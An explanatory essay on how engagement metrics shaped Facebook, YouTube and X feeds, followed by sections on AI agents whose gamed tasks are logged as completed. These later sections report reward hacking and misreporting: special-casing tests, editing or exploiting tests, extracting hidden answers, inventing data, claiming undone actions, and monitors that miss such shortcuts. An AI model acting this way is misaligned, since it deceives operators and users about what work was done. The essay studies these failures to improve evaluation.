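Facebook and YouTube have both asked users what they thought of particular posts and videos. Some of the answers contradicted the engagement metrics that shaped people's feeds, and so did warnings from the companies' own staff. Much of this became public through internal documents that reached journalists. Other claims come from employees, most of them anonymous, or from allegations in lawsuits. Experiments give the best evidence of the effects of changing a feed.

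### How a feed ranks posts

Users of Twitter, now called X, write about 400 million posts a day and each read only a few hundred, according to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*. The platform has to choose, and a general aim such as keeping people entertained doesn't tell a computer which post to show next. Platforms therefore typically rank posts by expected engagement. A model predicts how likely the user is to take each of several actions on a post, and the system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

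score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here p₁ is the predicted probability of the first action, such as a like, and w₁ is the weight, or number of points, for that action. The probabilities come from data on past behaviour, but people at the company choose the weights.

In 2018 Facebook adopted a point system that gave one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction and 30 for a substantial comment, as Hagey and Horwitz (2021) report in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal article based on internal documents. Suppose a feed ranks two posts with those weights, one a guide to repairing a bicycle and the other an insult to half the town. (The probabilities are invented, and Facebook's real formula had many more terms.)

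| Action | Weight | Probability, repair guide | Probability, insult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 30% | 5% |
| Emoji reaction | 5 | 2% | 4% |
| Comment | 30 | 1% | 3% |
| **Score** | | **0.70** | **1.15** |

The insult ranks first. If the company lowers the weight of a comment from 30 to 5 and changes nothing else, the guide scores 0.45 and the insult 0.40, so the order reverses. The two posts tie at a weight of 7.5.

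A comment calling a post's author a fool earns as many points as one thanking the author for the advice. More accurate predictions would not fix this, since the probabilities may already be exactly right. Divisive posts tend to attract more engagement. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* documents this for posts about political opponents on two large platforms, but notes that the finding is a correlation.

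### Facebook's change of 2018

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the News Feed, the personalised stream of posts where users spend most of their time, would favour interaction between friends and family. He cited research suggesting that passive viewing, especially of video, was worse for people's well-being, and said he expected time spent on Facebook to fall. According to internal memos, Facebook also made the change because comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017 and staff feared that people would eventually leave.

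The new goal was a metric called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, which adjusted the points above according to whether the people involved were friends, strangers or members of the same group. Facebook was replacing a crude proxy with one chosen partly for users' well-being, as critics of engagement metrics often recommend.

The change did well on the company's main measures. In tests in August 2018, time spent fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the decline in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved. In repeated surveys that summer, many users told Facebook's data scientists that their feeds had got worse. One memo reported that users found posts from close connections more meaningful, but according to Hagey and Horwitz, the extra reward for comments and reshares outweighed that benefit.

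Publishers and politicians adapted to the new weights, an example of the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law. Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, complained to Facebook that his staff felt pressure to make bad content. He cited a post mocking white people that had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race. In April 2019, two Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team estimated the change had led it to increase its share of negative posts from 50% to 80%.

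An ordinary A/B test would have missed this effect, because a party writes the same posts for users in both groups. The evidence for it is therefore weaker than the evidence for the change in daily users. The researchers' report is genuine, but it records what parties said about themselves, and a party may prefer to blame an algorithm for its own hostile posts. Peretti also had a motive to complain, because BuzzFeed's traffic had dropped by 13%. Insults and threats on public Facebook pages about Spanish politics rose by 43% over 15 months, but those months followed clashes over Catalan separatism, which could explain much of the rise.

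Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesman, replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. That is a fair answer to the broadest accusation, but not to the narrower claim in the memos that the change had made content on Facebook angrier.

Facebook's integrity team, which works on the quality and trustworthiness of content, proposed several remedies. One was to reduce "downstream MSI", a boost for posts that people further along a chain of reshares were likely to comment on or share. In early tests on civic and health posts, a smaller boost reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change for those subjects in spring 2020.

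Anna Stepanov, who led the work, then asked Zuckerberg to extend it. She wrote in a memo afterwards that he was open to testing the idea, but added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." This is the fifth step of the correction sequence, in which a developer tests the fix against the metric that rewarded the fault. The memo is good evidence of an outvoted failure, though it is one employee's account of a meeting. In August 2021, about 16 months later, Facebook announced wider tests that put less weight on predicted comments and shares for political posts. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said the company had concluded that the downsides of engagement metrics outweighed the benefits for sensitive subjects.

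### The weight on anger

Facebook's "angry" emoji is a more surprising case because the fix had almost no downside. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), a Washington Post article, uses internal documents to trace the reaction's weight, which was five likes in 2017, four in 2018, one and a half after a cut in 2020, and zero from September 2020.

Facebook initially gave all five of its new emoji reactions, including anger, the same weight, reasoning that a reaction took more effort than a like and so showed stronger feeling. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* criticises the Post's headline and opening for obscuring this. Techdirt is right about the company's original intention, but that does not excuse what happened once the evidence came in.

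A staff member had warned early on that favouring controversial posts might let in more spam and abuse. In 2019, data scientists confirmed that angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news. These reactions mattered because they were concentrated on a small number of bad posts. A team looking only at totals would have thought them trivial, since users clicked "angry" 429 million times a week, compared with 63 billion likes.

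Employees proposed lowering the weight in 2019, but managers rejected a worldwide change at the last minute. The recorded reason was that they were reluctant to treat one emotion differently from another. Some staff also argued that anger could be essential to protests against corrupt governments. The delay therefore came partly from a disagreement about values, not only from a wish to protect engagement.

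Facebook had rewarded angry reactions for three years because it believed strong reactions kept people engaged. When it set their weight to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and that users' activity did not change. Facebook raised the weights on "love" and "sad" at the same time, so these results reflect the combined changes.

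Other fixes failed because of how the ranking system scored posts. Facebook often demoted a suspect post by halving its score. An average post scored a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few reached a billion. Posts with scores that high stayed at the top of the feed even after their scores were halved.

### Posts that users called bad for the world

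In one Facebook experiment, demoting harmful content reduced engagement. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*, a New York Times article (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020), describes how staff asked users whether posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". Users were more likely to call posts bad if they had reached many people. The team trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad, then demoted them.

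The first version reduced the visibility of objectionable content but also lowered sessions, the number of times people opened Facebook. "The results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions," according to an internal summary that the Times reviewed. The team then demoted a larger set of posts less strongly. This left more of the objectionable content in people's feeds but did not reduce sessions or time spent, and the company approved it.

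A milder demotion can affect many more posts and still leave the worst ones in the same position. In the earlier example, multiplying the insult's score by 0.5 lowers it from 1.15 to about 0.58, which moves the repair guide ahead. Multiplying it by 0.8 lowers it only to 0.92, so the insult stays first.

Bing's engineers recommended trying to raise sessions per user, since satisfied people come back. At Facebook, that metric counted against the stronger fix. One explanation is that people open Facebook from habit or to find something to be angry about. But they may also have been choosing carefully. A user may enjoy a post about a rival party and still believe that such posts are bad for the country. The harm then falls on others, and no measure of the user's own satisfaction will record it.

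The internal summary is strong evidence for the order of events because it reports an experiment, but it is much weaker evidence for the size of the trade-off because the Times article does not give how far sessions fell. Joe Osborne, a Facebook spokesman, said that the company never changed the News Feed solely because of the effect on time spent, and that the people talking to the Times had no authority to make decisions.

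A company may reject a fix for reasons other than protecting its metrics. Facebook staff also designed a notice to tell users that they had interacted with false news. Two people told the Times that policy executives vetoed wider use of the notice because they feared it would go disproportionately to people who had shared false news from right-wing sites. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of integrity, denied this and said that the notice had worked less well than hoped.

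### Teenagers, and adults who stopped

In September 2021 the Journal also reported that Facebook knew of Instagram's harmful effects on teenage users, as Newser's *Facebook Tweaked Its News Feed, Saw 'Unhealthy Side Effects'* recounts. More internal documents came out in a Los Angeles trial that ended in March 2026 with a verdict against Meta (formerly Facebook) and Google (which owns YouTube). One contained the sentence "If we wanna win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens". Another reported that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep coming back to Instagram as to competing apps, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026).

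Instagram's minimum age is 13, so an 11-year-old who returns every day breaks the company's rule but still raises its retention figure. These documents show what Meta measured and wanted, but they do not measure harm. California's Attorney General (2026) and 50 others have proposed to settle the allegation that Meta's features drive compulsive use by children.

Zuckerberg testified that keeping young users safe had always been a priority. If people were not having a good experience, he asked, "why would they keep using the product?" This is the usual argument for retention as a measure of quality, and it is weakest for children, who are less able to judge what is good for them. The companies also argued that nobody had proved that social media causes mental illness. They said the plaintiff's troubles had other causes, including abuse at home.

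Allcott, Braghieri and two co-authors, working independently of Facebook, tested how the product affects people by having some of them stop using it. According to Stanford University's *Tuning out*, the economists recruited about 2,850 Americans who used Facebook for more than 15 minutes a day, and offered to pay a randomly chosen group to deactivate their accounts before the midterm elections of November 2018.

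People who left Facebook reported slightly higher well-being. They also became less politically polarised and knew less about the news. After the experiment ended, they used Facebook much less than before, so part of their earlier use may have been habit. A retention metric would have counted all of that earlier use as success.

But Allcott and Braghieri also estimated how much people would have to be paid to go without Facebook, and concluded that users gain a great deal from it even after allowing for mistakes in how they value it. The experiment is evidence of a modest harm to well-being alongside large benefits of other kinds. Its participants were ordinary users who agreed to take part, so the results reveal little about how Instagram affects an 11-year-old.

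### YouTube's watch time and the warnings of its staff

YouTube changed its main metric after realising in 2011 that people often clicked on videos with misleading titles and soon gave up on them. It began using watch time in its recommendations in 2012, and views immediately fell by 20%, according to YouTube's *On YouTube's recommendation system*. According to a 2019 Bloomberg investigation, reprinted in the Daily Herald as *YouTube executives ignored warnings, letting toxic videos run rampant*, the change also suited the business, because the company had concluded that more viewing meant more advertisements. It set a goal of a billion hours of viewing a day and reached it in October 2016.

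More than 20 current and recent employees told Bloomberg that management was unwilling to act on warnings for fear of reducing engagement. Yonatan Zunger, a Google privacy engineer and one of the few to give his name, had suggested before he left in 2016 that YouTube stop recommending videos that came close to breaking its rules. The head of policy's office rejected the idea. Other staff called the wider problem "bad virality".

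The way YouTube divided the work was part of the problem. Paul Covington, who helped design the recommendation system, was asked at a conference how engineers chose what to aim for. He said that the product division names a metric "and then we go and increase it". A former executive told Bloomberg that lawyers verbally advised staff outside the moderation team not to look for questionable videos, since knowing about them might weaken the company's legal position. If this account from a single anonymous source is true, some failures remained unseen because YouTube had a reason not to look.

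In early 2018 a YouTube employee grouped videos from the "alt-right", a loose far-right movement, into a category, like sport. By engagement, the group ranked with music, sport and gaming, according to two people. This ranking doesn't show how much YouTube depended on extreme videos, because it doesn't measure what viewers would have watched instead if YouTube had recommended those videos less.

YouTube, however, reports that demoting sensational tabloid videos raised total watch time by 0.5% over two and a half months, compared with leaving them alone. It also says that most viewers do not want "borderline" videos, which nearly break its rules, and that many advertisers avoid them. If these claims are right, some of the content that staff worried about reduced engagement over a long enough period, and management was slow to remove videos that were not even profitable. The result for tabloid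 videos may not hold for political ones.

YouTube also added surveys that ask some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars. It counts only time spent on videos rated four or five stars as "valued watchtime", and it trains a model to predict how other viewers would have answered. The surveys can detect a video that someone watched to the end and regretted. But like ratings of a flattering chatbot, they fail when people cannot judge what they were given. YouTube acknowledges that a person may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat. For news and science, it therefore relies on paid evaluators to judge accuracy and reputation, and lets their ratings override engagement.

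In January 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer videos that were borderline or contained harmful misinformation, much as Zunger had proposed. The change covered less than 1% of YouTube's content. Google's *Our ongoing work to tackle hate* (2019) reported that by June, views of this material from recommendations had fallen by more than half in the United States. In December, YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* reported that watch time for this material had fallen by an average of 70% after more than 30 changes.

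The 70% figure covers only viewing that came from recommendations of channels the viewer did not subscribe to. It compares four weeks in September and October with the period when the work began, without a control group. YouTube decided what counted as borderline. Total borderline viewing must have fallen by less than 70%. For example, if these recommendations had supplied half of it, a 70% cut would have reduced the total by 35%, provided nobody found the same videos another way.

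*Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (2022) points to two ways people find these channels other than through recommendations. It appeared after the changes of 2019, so it doesn't show how much recommendations mattered before then. The *YouTube Regrets Report* by Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, found a larger role for recommendations. Volunteers reported 3,362 videos they regretted watching between July 2020 and May 2021, and 71% of the reports concerned recommended videos. The volunteers were self-selected, so they may not be typical of YouTube users. Recommendations also account for a large part of all viewing on YouTube, so the 71% figure would count against them only if it were well above their share of the videos that people did not regret.

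### What the companies gave up

Both companies complain, with some justification, that critics use partial evidence. Journalists select the most striking memos from a large archive, and a company that studies its own faults will produce more such memos than one that does not. Much of the internal research also rests on surveys and correlations. For example, angry reactions may be more common on false stories without causing anyone to believe them.

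Both companies have accepted losses in a usage metric, but only in one they had decided to care less about as they moved to a different target. Facebook accepted less time spent in 2018 when it moved to MSI, and YouTube accepted a fifth fewer views in 2012 when it moved to watch time. A better test of a company's priorities is whether it would accept a loss in the metric it currently optimizes. According to Stepanov, Zuckerberg would not accept such a loss for a broad change to downstream MSI, and Facebook softened its demotion of "bad for the world" posts when sessions fell.

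Some evidence points the other way. According to two people familiar with the discussion, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, rejected a plan in October 2017 to pay YouTube's video makers based on engagement, partly because he thought it would push people further into what they already believed. A third person said the plan was simply too complicated. The plan could have made outrage much more profitable.

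### Tests by outside researchers

Outsiders can test a feed without the company's documents if its users agree to help. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. They collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking chose for each person and the ten latest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which list each came from.

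Twitter's engagement ranking chose tweets that expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility to political opponents (0.24) than the tweets in a chronological feed. Readers felt worse about their opponents afterwards (0.17). Participants said they wanted to see the ranked tweets slightly more than the chronological ones overall (0.06), but they wanted to see the ranked political tweets less (0.18). Twitter's internal A/B tests had found that the engagement ranking made people spend more time on the site.

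Separating political tweets from other tweets matters because a team that asked users only about the whole feed would have concluded that the ranking was a small success and missed the part people disliked.

Milli and colleagues also reordered each person's tweets by what that person said they wanted to see. This reduced anger and partisanship, but mostly by removing tweets from political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Ranking by what users say they want therefore addresses the harm they notice in themselves but leaves much of the harm to other people. The reordering used only about 20 tweets per person, half of them already chosen for engagement, so a platform with millions of posts might do better.

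A platform might gain users by ranking content partly by survey answers. The later version of the study by Milli and colleagues (2025) cites a workshop where 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed that this can improve retention.

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) links the mismatch to the algorithm's weights. The researchers collected the feeds of 715 American X users in autumn 2024 and had a language model label the values that each post expressed, such as caring or tradition. Posts from accounts that users followed matched the users' stated values moderately well (an average correlation of 0.30). Among those posts, the ones that the algorithm promoted tended to go against the users' values (−0.15).

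Replies may explain the mismatch, because people mostly liked and reposted what they agreed with but also replied to argue. Only 6.8% of the recorded actions were replies, yet X's published code gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a like. At that maximum weight, if every other action counted the same as a like, replies would supply about two-thirds of all the points. Epstein and colleagues recorded only 961 actions, from 149 people, and they say the explanation still needs a causal test. The mismatch was much larger for Democrats than for Republicans, and in a replication the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

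None of this establishes that feeds have a lasting effect on what people believe. The best evidence on that question comes from experiments Meta ran with outside academics around the 2020 US election (Iyer, 2023, *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*). Meta paid the research costs, according to the disclosure in *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*.

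Stanford Graduate School of Business' *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook's Role in Driving Polarization* describes an experiment in which researchers cut posts from like-minded sources by a third for more than 23,000 Facebook users. They saw less uncivil language and less content from known sources of misinformation, and spent as much time on Facebook as before. Neil Malhotra, quoted there, concludes that social media's role in increasing polarisation may be overstated, though it could have contributed in the past. Guess and colleagues tested the ranking algorithms of Facebook and Instagram in another of the experiments and, according to Milli and colleagues, found no significant effect on hostility between parties over periods of two weeks to three months.

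These results are strong evidence against the idea that a few months of engagement ranking makes individual users more hostile. They are compatible with the Twitter study, which recorded how people felt immediately after reading each tweet, because irritation may fade within hours. They cannot rule out the effect that the Polish party described, because changing some users' feeds for three months does not change what parties and publishers write. Everyone in the experiments was still reading posts by people who had spent years learning what the ranking rewarded.

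## AI agents whose gamed tasks are logged as completed

Developers of AI agents collect telemetry that records only signs that usually accompany a finished task, and an agent can produce those signs without finishing it. The developers therefore have to infer success, much as Facebook and YouTube had to guess what a post or video did for the person who saw it, even though a task such as repairing a program either gets done or doesn't.

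### A coding task with every field green

Suppose an online shop has a bug in its refunds. A customer bought an £80 coat at a 25% discount and so paid £60, but the shop's program refunds the full £80. A developer writes a test that requires a refund of £60 for this order and asks an agent to fix the program. A correct fix would apply the discount to every order. The agent instead adds one line:

`if price == 80 and discount == 25: return 60`

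Programmers call this special-casing the test. The program now gives the right refund for this price and discount, but still refunds too much on every other discounted order.

| Field | What sets it | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Exit status | The agent's run ended without an error | Success |
| Tests | The test suite ran on the new code | 214 of 214 passed |
| Ticket | The platform closes it when the tests pass | Closed |
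| Agent's summary | The model writes it | "Fixed refunds on discounted orders" |
| User's next message | The user wrote nothing more | No complaint |
| Edit | The line is still in the code a day later | Kept |

A correct fix would have produced the same six entries. They are also much weaker evidence than six independent checks, because the ticket, the summary and probably the user's silence all depend on the test result, and nobody tried a second order.

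An agent that admitted it could not find the bug would have left a failed test, an open ticket and perhaps an annoyed user. A developer who trains on these outcomes, or uses them to choose between versions, rewards special-casing the test over reporting the failure honestly.

### A customer who gives up

Suppose the shop has a customer-service bot and counts a conversation as resolved if the bot does not pass the customer to staff and the customer sends no message for 24 hours. A customer asks about a missing refund. The bot quotes the wrong rule and asks twice for the order number, and the customer closes the window. The log records a short conversation with no handover or further message, so the dashboard counts the case as resolved.

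Suppose a shop's support bot handles 1,000 conversations. It solves 600 and passes 250 to staff, and in the other 150 the customer gives up. The dashboard counts every conversation not passed to staff as resolved, so it shows a 75% resolution rate. The shop then makes the link to a human harder to find, and 100 of the 250 customers who would have reached staff give up instead. The resolution rate rises to 85% and staff costs fall, although the bot still solves only 600 cases. A survey at the end of the chat would miss most of the people who left early. The shop could find them by checking which "resolved" customers phone, write again or dispute the card payment within the next week.

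An agent can also reach the right result by breaking the rules. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) call this corrupt success in *Beyond Task Completion*. They tested three models on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers of an online shop or an airline under a written policy. The benchmark judges the outcome, for example whether the database ends up in the correct state. They then had GPT-5 check the transcripts for six kinds of violation, including breaking the policy, misstating it, inventing data and claiming actions the agent had not taken, and classed a success as clean if it had none of them.

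| Model | Shop, all successes | Shop, clean | Airline, all successes | Airline, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the recorded successes involved a violation, depending on the model and setting. A shop choosing by completion rate would prefer Mistral's model to Kimi, although Kimi had more successes without a violation. Mistral's model made up prices, confirmation numbers and flight details. After a customer confirmed an action, GPT-5 tended to promise it and then not carry it out. A customer who is told that a refund is on its way may leave satisfied and give a good rating.

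Under this measure, one misquoted rule cancels a success just as an unauthorised action does, so the table overstates how many of these cases did serious harm. GPT-5 also judged its own transcripts as well as those of the other models. Cao and colleagues checked all 131 corrupt successes in the airline setting by hand and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them for each model. They checked only cases GPT-5 had flagged, so the result doesn't show how many violations GPT-5 missed.

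### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

The clearest example of how far gamed tasks can distort a record is the June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models independently of their developers. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to an entire day. METR uses the results to estimate a 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

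METR counts a run as cheating if the model improves its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using strategies the task disallows. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol packed exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended on how it scored those runs.

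| Cheating runs count as | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing, because METR discards them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Not given; far outside the range where METR trusts its tasks |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement of what the model can do. The top of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. Discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data for several of its informative long tasks, because it considered none of the attempts at them honest.

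Suppose a model attempts one long task 20 times. It succeeds 6 times and fails 6 times without cheating, and passes the other 8 times by cheating. Its success rate is 30% if the cheating runs count as failures, 50% if they are dropped (6 of 12) and 70% if they count as successes.

An operator whose telemetry records only whether a task passed sees only the 70% figure and has no indication that the other two exist. METR could calculate all three because it checked the runs for cheating. It also had access to the model's raw reasoning, which most companies that deploy an agent do not see.

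The operator can't safely compare versions either. Suppose the old version of an agent completes 60 of 100 tasks honestly and games 5, while the new version completes 50 honestly and games 25. Logged completions rise from 65 to 75, so the operator ships the new version, even though it does less of the work. Gamed completions inflate the metric here as empty appeal does in the launch example, and the case for trusting the metric fails in the same way.

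Checking a random sample of the work gives an estimate of how many logged completions are false. If an engineer carefully checks 100 randomly chosen completions and finds 12 false ones, the share of false completions in the whole log is probably between 7% and 20%. This is practical for small repairs, but for tasks that would take a person a week, checking 100 could use up much of the labor the agent was supposed to save.

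The 11.3-hour figure could be too high, because any cheating that METR failed to detect still counts as success. It could also be too low, because some of the runs METR marked as failures might have succeeded legitimately if the model had not found a shortcut. METR judges from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol is not far beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks, so it does not take the 270-hour figure seriously as a measure of ability.

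The rate of cheating in METR's tests does not carry over directly to ordinary use, because METR's tasks come with a scoring system that a model can attack and much office work does not. METR adds that the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can change how often a model cheats. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published account. METR says that it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result, and the account includes the unflattering finding about cheating.

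### Tests that only a shortcut can pass

Researchers can measure the same tendency more cleanly with tasks that have no honest solution. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests in two existing coding benchmarks to contradict the written instructions. For example, if the instructions are to write a function that recognises prime numbers, an altered test might pass only if the function returns false for 7. The researchers told the agents to put the instructions first, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was flawed, so any agent that passed had taken a shortcut.

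On tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real repairs to open-source software, GPT-5 passed 76% of the impossible versions in which one expected value in the tests had been changed. When the tests contradicted each other, GPT-5 passed 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% and OpenAI's o3 passed 49%. On short, self-contained programming problems with one changed value, GPT-5 passed only 2.9%.

The Claude models' usual shortcut was to edit the tests, despite the instruction not to. GPT-5 once wrote an error code that counted as equal to any text, so two contradictory checks both passed. Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote a function that counted how often a test had called it and gave a different answer the second time.

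The study measures what an agent does when it cannot pass the tests honestly. Real tests seldom contradict the task's instructions, so these percentages don't show how often agents take shortcuts in everyday work. An agent also cannot pass honestly when a task is too hard for it, but Zhong and colleagues found more shortcuts on the impossible versions of easy tasks than on those of hard ones, so shortcuts can't be assumed to increase with difficulty.

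Operators can change the rate without changing the model:

- Stricter wording cut GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1% on short problems with contradictory tests. On the SWE-bench tasks it helped much less, with a fall from 66% to 54%.
- Hiding the tests brought the rate close to zero, but the agents then did worse on genuine tasks.
- Letting the agent stop and flag the task for a person cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. It did much less for Claude Opus 4.1.

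Allowing several submissions, with feedback on failed tests, raised the average pass rate across models from 80% to 83% on genuine SWE-bench tasks and from 33% to 38% on the impossible ones with contradictory tests. A team that saw only passes would count both increases as gains, even though a pass on an impossible task means the model gamed the tests.

Zhong and colleagues also had other models read the transcripts to catch the shortcuts. These monitors caught 86% to 89% of them on the short problems, but only 42% to 65% on the SWE-bench tasks. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 was supposed to stop a program from relying on outdated settings, but a test required the outdated setting to take precedence. Claude complied with the test and justified this as "backward compatibility", which the monitor accepted.

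### Patches that pass the tests and fail review

A failed task can also be logged as completed when the agent has not gamed anything. Tests check only what somebody thought to test, so an honest attempt can pass them all and still be wrong.

In March 2026, METR published a study in which four open-source maintainers reviewed 296 patches written by AI agents for SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench that people had checked for bad tests. The reviewers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. As a baseline, they also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, and accepted 68%. METR divides each model's acceptance rate by this baseline, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted scores 50%.

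After that adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Across five models, the latest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, the maintainers' scores averaged 24 percentage points lower than the automatic test scores.

Some patches did not fix the reported problem or broke other code, so a log that called them complete was wrong. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, and a user who wanted working code might be quite happy with those. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer would usually revise the patch and resubmit it. METR also thinks that better prompting could remove many of the faults. The study is good evidence that test results overstate how much work is finished, but weaker evidence of what agents could do with a reviewer's comments.

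### A browser used as a calculator

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports that GPT-5.1 Thinking, a model OpenAI had released, learned to call its web search tool superficially, as if it were a calculator. OpenAI calls this "calculator hacking".

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) classifies this behavior as a new form of reward hacking. The label implies that searching had earned reward in training even when there was nothing to look up. A log of tool use would record each of these calls as a search, and a count of answers that drew on the web would rise. The sum may well be correct, so the user has no reason to complain. The direct harm is probably small, but the record of what the model did is misleading.

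The OpenAI researchers looked for a way to find such behaviour before release. They took real conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next reply, and used automated graders to check those replies for misbehaviour. Applied in retrospect, this audit would have found calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 before the launch.

Forecasting how often it would happen was harder. For the later GPT-5.4, the method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns of conversation, but the real figure was 35.2, or about one turn in 2,800. This was the largest error among the 20 kinds of misbehaviour that Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tracked. They attributed it mainly to differences between the simulated setting and the real one. Tools are hard to simulate because the result of a search or database query depends on the state of the world at the time.

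OpenAI also tracks a category called "misrepresenting work completion", which is similar to false completion. Outsiders would struggle to estimate its rate. Sheahan and Carroll repeated the forecasting exercise with public conversations collected in 2023 and 2024, and the forecasts for three recent models were right to within a factor of about three on average. But the errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most closely tied to agents, including this one, than for the rest.

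### Feeling faster and being faster

Users can be wrong about whether an agent helps them, so their impressions are not a reliable check on the log. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. Domenic, a participant, gives the number of tasks as 246. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% (METR, 2026), but the developers thought that AI had sped them up, as Bowley (2026) points out in *METR’s developer productivity research*.

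This gap makes a developer's satisfaction weak evidence that the agent saved time, even when the developer is an expert working on familiar code. The gap is not misbehaviour, because the agent may have done everything the developer asked. The extra time may have gone on writing requests, waiting and checking the results.

The result is also out of date. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten people from the first trial took part again, and their tasks took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits' tasks took 4% less time with AI, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

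METR considers even these figures unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would otherwise take 20. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most, and METR thinks the true gain is probably larger than it measured.

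Survey estimates are much higher. Respondents to a survey by METR (2026), published in May, estimated that AI had increased the value of their work 1.3 times by March 2025 and 2 times by March 2026. METR gives tentative reasons to doubt the size of these estimates. Its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they had the earlier trial in mind.

Counts of activity also don't show whether an agent's work was useful. METR mentions that Claude Code writes about 4% of the commits (saved changes to code) on GitHub, the main site where programmers share their work. That figure measures adoption, and it would be the same whether the changes saved their users time, slowed them down or sat in projects that nobody runs.

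### When faulty work comes to light

Broken software is easier to notice than flattery because it eventually causes something to fail. A shop whose checkout page crashes will hear about it within minutes, but a person may never learn that a chatbot was wrong to take their side in a quarrel. Cursor's engineers relied on a version of this argument when they said that real users with work to do are harder to fool than a benchmark.

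The argument holds for tasks whose results somebody uses soon, where a failure is obvious and the person who sees it has a reason to report it. Examples include repairing a crash, building a web page and converting a file that a colleague is waiting for. Many everyday coding tasks are like this, so there is good reason to expect that the worst special-casing would not last long in a busy product.

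Later use is much less likely to expose a gamed task when people rarely exercise the work or cannot easily judge it. A backup script that saves nothing seems fine until somebody needs the backup. A security check that lets everyone through causes no errors for honest users. An agent that deletes a failing test removes the warning that would have revealed the problem. An analysis with invented figures may inform a decision without any later result showing that the figures were false.

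The error was also harder to catch because the shop's program refunded too much, and few customers write in to report that. They would have complained within days if it had refunded too little. The loss would show up in the accounts, perhaps months later, and somebody would then have to trace it to a ticket logged as closed.

The metric may stay wrong even after someone notices the failure. When the accountant reports the refunds, the shop opens a new ticket, and the agent closes that one too. The dashboard shows two completed tasks where a proper repair would have produced one. To avoid this, the developer has to link the second ticket to the first and remove the first from the count.

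## When it pays a firm to leave a harmful feature in place

The shop whose program refunds too much will repair the fault once its accountant finds it, because the shop bears the loss. With a flattering chatbot or a compulsive feed, users bear most of the harm and the developer keeps the revenue. A developer that cares only about profit will then fix the fault if

expected liability + lost reputation > profit given up by the fix

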